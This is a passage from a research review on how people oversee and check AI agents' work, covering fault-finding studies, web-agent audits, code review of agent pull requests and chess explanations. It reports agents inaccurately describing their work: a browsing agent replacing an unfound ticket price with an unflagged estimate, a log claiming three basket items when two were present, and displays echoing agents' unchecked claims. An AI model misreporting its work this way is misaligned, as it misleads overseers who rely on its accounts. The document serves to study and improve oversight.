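People who did not build the agent need more help. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier comparison by the same group, with 22 students who had played strategy games. The 11 who saw the planning agent's tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation of its reasoning, compared with 20 from those who saw an agent that did not plan ahead, but only nine of the 48 reported a possible fault. The researchers concluded that participants had to invent a way of working through the explanation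 while trying to understand it.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to review an AI agent's decisions, adapted from the After-Action Review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen. The reviewer then states what did happen, explains why, and records what they have learned. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

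Khanna and colleagues tested the method on 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games and had never taken a course in AI. Everyone watched the same game, which paused at two decisions, and saw the same parts of the agent's tree. Those parts contained ten faults that had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions rarely found the subtle ones.

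Both groups predicted the agent's next purchase and then described what it did. The 33 people in the review group also wrote why they thought it did that and what they would change. They had to finish each row of the tree before starting another. For every problem they reported, they answered the same questions and could add a label. The other 32 people moved around the tree as they liked and only marked and described problems.

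| | Problems reported per person | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without structured review | 6.3 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| With structured review | 13.2 | 0.233 | 0.179 |

Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of reported faults that are real. Reviewers earned one point for marking a fault's location and one for describing it, so an average recall of 0.233 equals fully reporting 2.3 of the ten faults, compared with 0.8 in the other group. The precision figures slightly understate reviewers' accuracy, because a second report of the same fault counted against them, as would a real fault outside the ten.

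Precision rose along with recall, so the review group's extra reports don't seem to have brought the increase in false alarms that usually follows when someone reports twice as many problems. The evidence for the rise in precision is weaker than for the rise in recall, because it only just reached statistical significance and was not significant when the researchers analysed the two main types of fault separately. They also write that the review group was almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and recall itself roughly tripled.

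In one of the ten faults, the opponent buys its first building for producing immortals, and the agent predicts two immortals in the next position. There can be at most one, because a building makes one unit per round. To catch this, a reviewer has to remember the production rule, count the buildings in one part of the tree and count the troops in another.

Both groups predicted the agent's move, so prediction cannot explain the gap between them. Predicting first may still keep reviewers from passively going along with the agent, as Dodge and colleagues think. The gap could come from the extra questions, the fixed order or the labels. It could also come partly from time, since the review group spent significantly longer on both decisions.

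The labels give some idea of how the more successful reviewers worked. Reviewers who used labels about counting, such as "battlefield counting issues", or about the agent's reasoning, such as "bad prediction", tended to score higher, while those who just numbered their problems tended to do slightly worse. This does not show that labelling helps, because better reviewers may simply write more informative labels.

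Even with the structured review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults. The researchers had also exaggerated most of the faults, cut the tree down to parts that contained them, and told everyone to look for problems in a game the agent would lose. Overseers seldom have these advantages. But the sessions lasted only two hours, including a 30-to-40-minute tutorial, and Khanna and colleagues think more time would have helped.

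### Turning one fault into a search for others

A reviewer who finds one fault can use a computer to search for others like it. After the developers noticed the base that regained health, they wrote a script to search six games the agent had lost. In four of them, shortly before losing, the agent had predicted that a base would regain health.

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool based on this idea. The reviewer writes a rule, for example that a base's health must never increase from one position to the next. The software then searches all the agent's trees from a game and highlights the predictions that break the rule. Unlike a saliency map, which shows what influenced the agent's choice, these highlights show where the agent's predictions violate the reviewer's rule.

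In one game it lost, the agent predicted 103,520 steps from one position to the next. In 26,540 of them, about 26%, the opponent's top base regained health, which breaks one of the game's basic rules. The agent won 80 to 90% of its games against various other agents, so its win rate did not show how often its reasoning broke this rule.

Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to write rules of their own. The students had studied the kind of machine learning involved but did not know the game. After half an hour of instruction, they wrote 126 rules in total. The researchers judged 98 to be sound and 16 to be wrong. The other 12 described things that usually hold, so a violation would be worth investigating. Because the software applies every rule everywhere, a wrong one may flag many good predictions.

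The number of rules was a poor guide to how much they covered. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about the permitted ranges of a few quantities. Another wrote only 13, but they covered 10 of the 15 kinds of violation the researchers identified. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the tool improved on reading the tree.

The method also needs an agent that records its steps in a database-searchable form. An agent that uses a web browser leaves mostly prose and screenshots. Software can search those for a price but may not be able to tell whether the agent found the price on a website or guessed it.

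### A ticket price the agent could not find

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check records of this kind. They used Magentic-UI, a research system with an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets.

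The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year. Participants and the agent completed this task 12 times and got it wrong ten times. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

An error in the price of one child's ticket counts four times, so an estimate that is $5 too high makes the passes look $20 better than they are. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The participants who noticed the estimate disagreed about how to correct it. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and some wanted to use the average price, while others wanted the highest or the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington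 State, where residents can get a different price. Two people noticed that assumption, one because of a question from the system and the other because they happened to be watching.

The agent's record of its own actions could also be wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping basket and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

In the second study, the researchers summarised finished tasks in three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave a short written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged two wrong answers and one right one with each display. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

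| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. Participants judged both right and wrong answers most accurately with the specification, so it did not just make them more likely to reject answers. But each display came with its own tasks, and two unusually difficult wrong answers could account for the flowchart's low score.

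The specification may also have helped because it led people back to the evidence. Participants took longest with it and consulted the agent's full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. One participant found it so confusing that they "mainly had to go check the whole trajectory" themselves.

The third study was better controlled. The researchers compared the original display with a new one that linked the specification to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. The first two columns below are again derived from the published averages.

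| Display | Right answers accepted (of 24) | Wrong answers accepted (of 24) | Average time to catch an error | Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 11 | 271 seconds | 3.6 |
| New | 24 | 11 | 230 seconds | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because people accepted two more correct answers, out of 48 judgements in total. They still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, and were more confident about them. With so few participants, the change in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance, and the time saving could be due to chance.

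Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that false green ticks, copied from the agent's account, made participants overconfident. They also note that participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear when people check answers less thoroughly.

### When the reviewer would have done the same

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others wrote that the steps looked logical.

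Overseers can find faults by comparing the agent's method with their own. In a task that depended on reviews by people with children, one participant noticed that the agent had never opened the individual reviews to check whether they mentioned a child. Another said they would check again whenever the agent took a path they would not have taken. An overseer who knows how to do a task knows which steps to look for and can notice when one is missing.

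However, this comparison mostly tests the plan. Anyone might plan the aquarium task by looking up the prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the cost of the passes. The agent would have followed the same plan whether it found the youth price or made one up. A reviewer who recognises the plan as their own learns that it was sensible, but not whether each step succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its plan matches the reviewer's in 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A matching plan then lowers the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 47%, while a different plan raises it to 67%. In this case, the reviewer has good reason to investigate when the plans differ, but almost no reason to be reassured when they match.

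Imagining the process could make the problem worse, because someone who pictures looking up a ticket price will probably picture finding it. This would resemble the way mathematicians fill gaps in a proof, but they can supply a missing reason from their knowledge of the subject. A reviewer can't use expertise to work out whether the agent found the price on a particular occasion. Participants gave their reasons after reaching a verdict, so the study can't show that they filled the gap this way. The flowchart emphasized the overall process most, so its low score fits the idea, but the tasks differed too much to rely on that.

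An unfamiliar method is not always a fault, so a reviewer who rejected every departure from their own method would reject some good work. In the recipe task, three attempts produced reasonable lists using a method the researchers had not anticipated.

Participants in the third study often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations and whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Participants in all three studies worked at a large technology company and had used agents before, but they were not chosen for expertise in the tasks. The studies show how experienced agent users can make mistakes, but they did not test whether specialists would do better or whether automatically generated displays would work as well as the hand-made ones.

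### A specialist's quick check

The researchers in the fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh visited did have expertise in the task. In another test there, an agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Software had already recorded the position of each leg tip in every frame of the video. The agent had to turn those positions into speeds, smooth out the noise and separate fast movement from slow.

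The lead researcher began with a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't alternate, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts. The check takes a glance, but it relies on knowing how flies walk. It is also a stricter test than asking whether the process looks reasonable, because the agent could describe a sensible process and still produce a plot that fails.

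The plot can miss timing errors. The agent may move data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB, where the first frame is numbered 0 and 1 respectively. If it forgets to convert the numbers, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the two lines on the plot still alternate. If a leg changed between stance and swing every ten frames, the shift would mislabel one frame in ten, always at the moment of change. A reviewer would need a separate check on timing, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

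The team also debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. The team's supervisor worried that very detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. This would matter less to someone who only wants to audit the work. An instruction to average each fly's speed before averaging the group gives reviewers a standard to judge by before the agent's own version can influence them. But Passi and Singh point out that users who have to spell out every important detail lose much of the benefit of delegating. In one small trial, the detailed instructions also cost more to run, although the agent did slightly better with them.

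This fieldwork shows how a fault can pass a sensible check, but not how often that happens. The team was also testing agents, so it checked the agents' work more thoroughly than most users would.

### Programmers reviewing code

Far more specialists review agents' work in software development. Coding agents submit changes as pull requests, which are proposals to alter a shared project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites a dataset of nearly a million that agents opened in less than a year.

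Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 such requests in popular projects, of which 12,975 had a recorded review. It found that of those 12,975, other agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. These figures probably understate human involvement, because some maintainers may have looked at a change without leaving a comment.

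When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to discuss it slightly more than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion. This could mean that reviewers check AI-generated code more carefully, or that it has more problems.

An experiment can separate these explanations by keeping the code the same. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, with seven years' experience on average, as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but a comment attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Each passage had this label for only some participants. Participants looked at labelled passages longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations, which the researchers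 used as a measure of thoroughness, was about the same with or without the label.

The label may not be the only reason participants looked longer at the labelled code. It came with a coloured highlight and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, while unlabelled passages had neither. Participants may have been responding to the highlight or comparing the code with the prompt, rather than showing distrust of AI.

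The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the extra looking may not have improved the reviews. The interviews show more about how people worked. Fourteen participants used the prompt, some as background and others as a requirement to check the code against. Using it as a requirement is closer to an audit because the reviewer compares the code with what somebody asked for, rather than with a guess about what the code is for.

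Experienced programmers can also disagree about whether code is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches (small changes meant to fix a bug). Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them, or 62%. The developers did not maintain the projects, so they may not have known every unwritten requirement. Automatically generated tests exposed faults in several patches that earlier reviewers had accepted.

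Passing a project's existing tests is not enough to show that a patch is correct, either. The same review describes 1,988 patches from one repair tool that all looked plausible, but only 83 were correct. A reviewer of a patch that passes its tests still has to ask what those tests leave out.

Running suitable tests can give reviewers information that they can't get from reading the agent's account. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), six language models reviewed a coding agent's patches along with evidence from its run. When the evidence was clearly structured but unchecked, the models caught more defects but also rejected more correct patches, which suggests that they mainly became stricter. When the evidence included results from the official tests, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches. This is a best case, because reviewers seldom have tests that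 good, and people may respond differently from models. But the result fits the Magentic-UI studies, where a tidy checklist repeated the agent's claims without testing them.

A reviewer can also test whether a suspicious claim in the agent's reasoning affected the result. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers identify a defect in a failed patch and look for a false claim that might have caused it. They then return to the point just before the agent submitted its work, send a message correcting the claim, and ask the agent to revise the patch. If the defect disappears, the claim may well have caused it. But the agent might have found the defect just because someone asked it to look again, so a reviewer would need to compare the result with a run in which the message asks for a revision without correcting anything.

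## Explanations built from patterns, alternatives and stated assumptions

An explanation can name a familiar pattern, show what happens after the opponent's best reply, or list what the agent assumed. Each of these is a claim that could be false, so the reviewer can test it. A highlight only marks a place, and the reviewer has to work out what it is supposed to prove.

### Naming the pattern

Strong players remember positions as patterns, so "the knight is pinned to the king" may tell them more than two highlighted squares. They can also check this claim, because an enemy bishop, rook or queen must be in line with the knight and the king, with nothing else in between. Chess terms like "pressure" and "initiative" are vaguer. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which presents a way to check machine-written commentary claim by claim, classifies them as unverifiable, separately from claims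 about where a piece stands or what it attacks.

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that explains chess moves through 21 concepts, such as king safety and passed pawns. The researchers used Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, to score 200,000 positions for each concept, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring 5%. They ran these through Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, and found the boundary that best separated the two groups in the network's internal values. A new position's distance from that boundary is its score for the concept.

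To explain a move, the program compares the scores before and after it. It then gives GPT-4o, a language model, the concepts whose scores changed most, the engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the opponent's pieces. Five club players rated comments on 50 moves. The first three columns below are average ratings on a scale of 0 to 1, and the last two are error rates.

| Commentary | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency | Illegal moves or absent pieces | Wrong evaluation |
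|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 20% | 34% |

The concepts mostly removed errors that a reviewer could see by glancing at the board. They did not reduce wrong evaluations, which are harder to catch. The finished comments were far more fluent than the human ones but no more correct, so a reviewer who judged them by their style would trust them too much. Nobody tested whether the comments helped players reject a bad move.

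A comment can also be true but beside the point. In the position where an agent plays Re8 and overlooks a black bishop, the comment that Black's back rank is weak would be true whether or not the bishop can save the king. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether explanations hold beyond a single board by turning them into short programs and scoring the programs on new boards. Concept-guided commentary scored 0.051, barely above a baseline of 0.031, while the paper's own method scored 0.296. One comment on a knight move was that the knight was in the centre, which is also true of many bad moves. The comparison is a little unfair to the commentary, which was not meant to run as code.

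### Sound reasoning that matches no known pattern

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns that human players do not already have. AlphaZero is an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching a tree of continuations. The researchers took the line it preferred and a worse line from the same tree, and recorded the network's internal values, z, at each step of both. They then looked for a set of weights, v, such that at every step

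v · z(preferred line) > v · z(worse line)

The dot means multiplying each internal value by its weight and adding up the products. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero. The resulting set of weights is the concept. It has no name, so people have to infer its meaning from the positions that fit it.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had seldom chosen the right move in positions of that kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped any concept that patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently reproduce better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

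Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of these concepts without being told what they were. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

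The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

The scoring raises a further problem for oversight, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero had a blind spot, the lessons could have passed it on to the grandmasters, and their scores would still have risen.

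In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, so that Black attacks it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and get a better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. A reviewer who looked only for familiar patterns might see the move to g5 as wasted and reject it. Even when grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move, they sometimes chose another, according to the longer preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

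Translating such a move into human terms may not explain it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could tell from its early layers, with about 80 to 85% accuracy, whether a position showed a human concept such as control of the centre. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, not far above guessing. The concepts may still be there in a form these methods cannot detect, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's internal values. But a program that has to pick from a fixed list of human concepts will name some even when none of them explains the move. It would be better for the program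 to report that no familiar pattern applies and give the reviewer a line of play to check.

### The opponent's best reply

For the Re8 position, an explanation could claim that no black piece can capture on e8 or block on f8. A reviewer can test this by checking each black piece against those two squares. The king is too far away to capture the rook and cannot block a check on itself, and the pawns only move away from the back rank. The claim therefore depends on the bishop. It is true if the bishop is on b7, where it reaches neither square, and false if the bishop is on d6, where it can block on f8.

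Unlike a saliency map, the claim covers every black piece, including the one the agent overlooked, so it gives the reviewer a reason to look at that piece.

An incomplete claim can mislead, though. "No black piece can capture on e8" is true in both positions, and a reviewer who checked only that would accept a false checkmate. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know that a player can answer a check by capturing, blocking or moving the king. Few other fields have such a complete list of what to check. A programmer who reads that nothing else uses a function can search the project for it, but may not know that another team's program depends on it.

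A line of play has a similar weakness if the agent chooses the opponent's replies, because it will leave out any reply it has overlooked. Summaries can also omit replies. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) prompts a language model to turn an engine's tree of moves and replies into a short description, which may leave out the branch containing the reply that refutes the plan.

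One safeguard is to have another program check the line. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), the model that grades each explanation also receives the results of an automatic check for blunders in the explanation's main line. Overseers of agents seldom have a checking program as reliable as a chess engine. Another safeguard is to let reviewers enter their own replies and see how the agent would answer, much as Schut and colleagues suggested for chess players.

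One good reply is enough to refute a move, but confirming the move requires checking every reply. If Black has 30 possible replies at each turn, a claim about the next two turns covers 900 lines of play, so it matters whether the agent has proved its claim or only estimated it. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, generate explanations that make this distinction. In one game, the explanation states that one of 23 available moves leads to a proven win in two turns, and gives the most likely continuation.

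Kowalski and colleagues' explanations of estimates are harder to use. In one from a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five in a row, the chosen move is given a 54.91% chance of winning and another move is described as better by 45.09%, which implies that the other move was certain to win. That 100% probably came from very few trials, but a reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had blundered. Kowalski and colleagues give examples of their explanations but did not test them on users.

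### What the agent assumed, did not find or did not examine

Patterns and lines of play are little help when the agent has made up a fact. An explanation could list the facts the agent made up, like the youth ticket price in the aquarium task, along with other gaps in its work.

| Entry | Example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | The family lives outside Washington State | Confirm or correct it |
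| Not found | Youth ticket price, replaced by an estimate | Look up the price |
| Not examined | Individual recipe reviews | Open a few of them |

People often include such information when they explain something to a colleague. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, observed 13 radiologists and trainees explaining chest X-rays to others in their field. The explainers pointed to a region, named what they saw there and inferred what it might mean, sometimes adding a next step. They expressed doubt at every stage and could raise alternatives, for example that a hazy patch might be an artefact of the image. Kaufman and Kirsh compare this with an AI explanation that consisted of a heat map labelled "pulmonary edema" with a probability of 0.824. A reader cannot tell from that single number whether the doubt is about the patch or its cause.

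Kaufman and Kirsh studied how radiologists convince one another, but did not test whether listeners catch mistakes. The closest evidence on that comes from studies of the specification display, which lists an agent's assumptions. The display did not reduce false acceptances in the better-controlled study.

An agent can list only the gaps it knows about. If it has overlooked a bishop, it will not report the bishop as unexamined, and a reviewer may take a short list as a sign of thorough work. Software could independently supply some of the missing entries, for example by comparing the files in a project with those the agent opened, but an agent can open a file and still ignore what is in it. In a long list, a reviewer can easily miss one important guess among thirty trivial ones. Sorting the entries by how much each could change the answer might help.

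### Judging before the answer appears

In all these formats, the reviewer may still see the agent's conclusion first, and a first idea can narrow what an expert notices. Reviewers could avoid this by reaching their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which explanations shown too early anchored people's decisions. Kunar's experiments on finding cancers also supported searching the image before seeing the computer's marks.

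Judging first is only a partial protection. In the hiring experiment, it did not stop the AI's reasoning from crowding out what people knew.

Judging first also takes time. Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think harder before they accept advice, improves accuracy but slows people down, requires more effort or leaves them less satisfied. If an agent has done a day's work, a reviewer who first worked out the answer alone would lose the benefit of delegating. A reviewer may also become attached to that answer, as people did in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled. A player who had already settled on moving the bishop to e3 might be less willing to see the point of g5.

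A quicker version would be to write down only what a sound method must include. A biologist could note "average each fly first" in a few seconds and then look for that step. This suggestion is inferred from experiments in which people gave a full answer first, so it may not work as well. The right amount of preparation probably also depends on the job. Drawing on earlier research and workshops with interface designers, Simkute (2024) proposes in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* that explanations should match the way experts decide under different levels of risk and time pressure.

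### Whether the reviewer can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it highlights the path, you can prove the answer right by following the path to the exit. By contrast, highlighted words in a film review do not prove that the review is favourable, because the rest of the text may be scathing.

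Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation made verification possible. It did in five, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence that explanations helped the combination outperform both. The split is impressive, but they did the sorting themselves when the results were already known.

Verification can make even a poor adviser useful. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right and h the share a person gets right alone. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem unaided, then

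accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%, so together they are right 82% of the time (10% + 90% × 80%). This calculation assumes that checking the AI's answers never fails and that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than other cases.

Many explanations let a person check only part of an answer. If a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, the person can tell that the path is wrong but not whether another path exists. When the task is to find the nearest of three exits, the path to one exit doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they did not test this. Their example is a good argument for showing the alternatives an agent rejected. For some questions, such as whether a person will commit another crime, nobody can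 verify the answer at the time.

The theory also does little to predict whether people will make the effort to check answers. Most participants in the Theta experiment never opened the links that would have let them do so. Checking also takes knowledge, since a reviewer has to recognise a valid solution, so experts should have an advantage.

A more serious objection for overseers is that the explanation may not show how the agent actually reached its answer. Fok and Weld reply that this matters little for a single decision, because the answer is right if it passes the check. That is reasonable for a maze, but an overseer usually has to decide whether to rely on the agent again. An agent that ignores bishops can play a correct Re8, give an explanation that passes every check, and lose the next game. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations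 may help with debugging a system or predicting how well it will generalise.

### An explanation with nothing in it

People may not notice when an explanation gives them nothing to check. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited about 100 online workers to practise simple chess puzzles and then solve new ones without help. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the best move. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

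The score was 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), so solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds earned 0.129.

| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the empty group, but its lead over the group without explanations could be due to chance. The result is also less certain because Shymanski and colleagues excluded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, though they excluded similar shares from each group.

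The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the program explained its moves. During practice, the group given empty explanations outscored the group given none. A company that asked its reviewers which explanations they liked, or measured their performance only while the explanations were on screen, could therefore choose useless ones. The recommendations in the study were always correct, so it does not show whether naming a pattern helps people catch a bad recommendation.

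### A fair test of the formats

A better experiment would use reasoning whose faults the researchers already know, including correct answers reached by bad steps. For example, an agent could argue that Re8 is checkmate because the pawn on g7 stops Black's bishop from reaching f8. If the bishop is on b7, Re8 is checkmate, but the reason is false because the bishop could not reach f8 even without the pawn. If the bishop is on d6, the same argument gives a wrong answer because the bishop can block the check on f8.

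| Answer | Reasoning | Correct verdict on the reasoning | Mistake the case can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound and familiar | Accept | General suspicion |
| Right | Sound but unfamiliar | Accept | Rejecting whatever matches no known pattern |
| Right | Flawed | Reject | Checking only the answer |
| Wrong | Flawed | Reject | Following a persuasive explanation |

Reviewers would judge the answer and the reasoning separately, and would have to identify any fault they reported. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected a case for a bad reason would get credit for catching the fault. In some cases, the fault should be a missing step.

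The control group, which gets no explanation, should still get the agent's plain trace, because people cannot audit reasoning they have not seen. Other groups would get the same trace with highlights, named patterns, the opponent's best reply or a list of assumptions. One more group should get uninformative sentences of similar length, to test whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. The agent, or software with no access to the list of faults, should produce the additions, because researchers who wrote them could reveal the faults.

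The experiment should include experts and novices, chosen by their results on separate cases with known faults, since years of practice are a poor guide to skill. Experts could also judge some cases outside their specialty, which would help separate the effect of knowing the material from other differences between the groups. Half the participants in each group could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer.

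Such a study would have to be larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 1.0 to 1.5, it would need about 230 verdicts on sound reasoning and 230 on flawed reasoning for each format. If every reviewer judged ten cases of each kind, measuring the effect in both groups would take 23 experts and 23 novices per format. The true number is higher, because verdicts by the same person or on the same case are not independent. Detecting a similar difference between how much a format helps experts and how much it helps novices would take about twice as many people.

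Faults should also be rare in at least part of the experiment, because people who expect a fault in half the cases will look harder than they would at work. If one case in twenty were flawed, collecting 230 verdicts on flawed reasoning would take 4,600 verdicts for each format.
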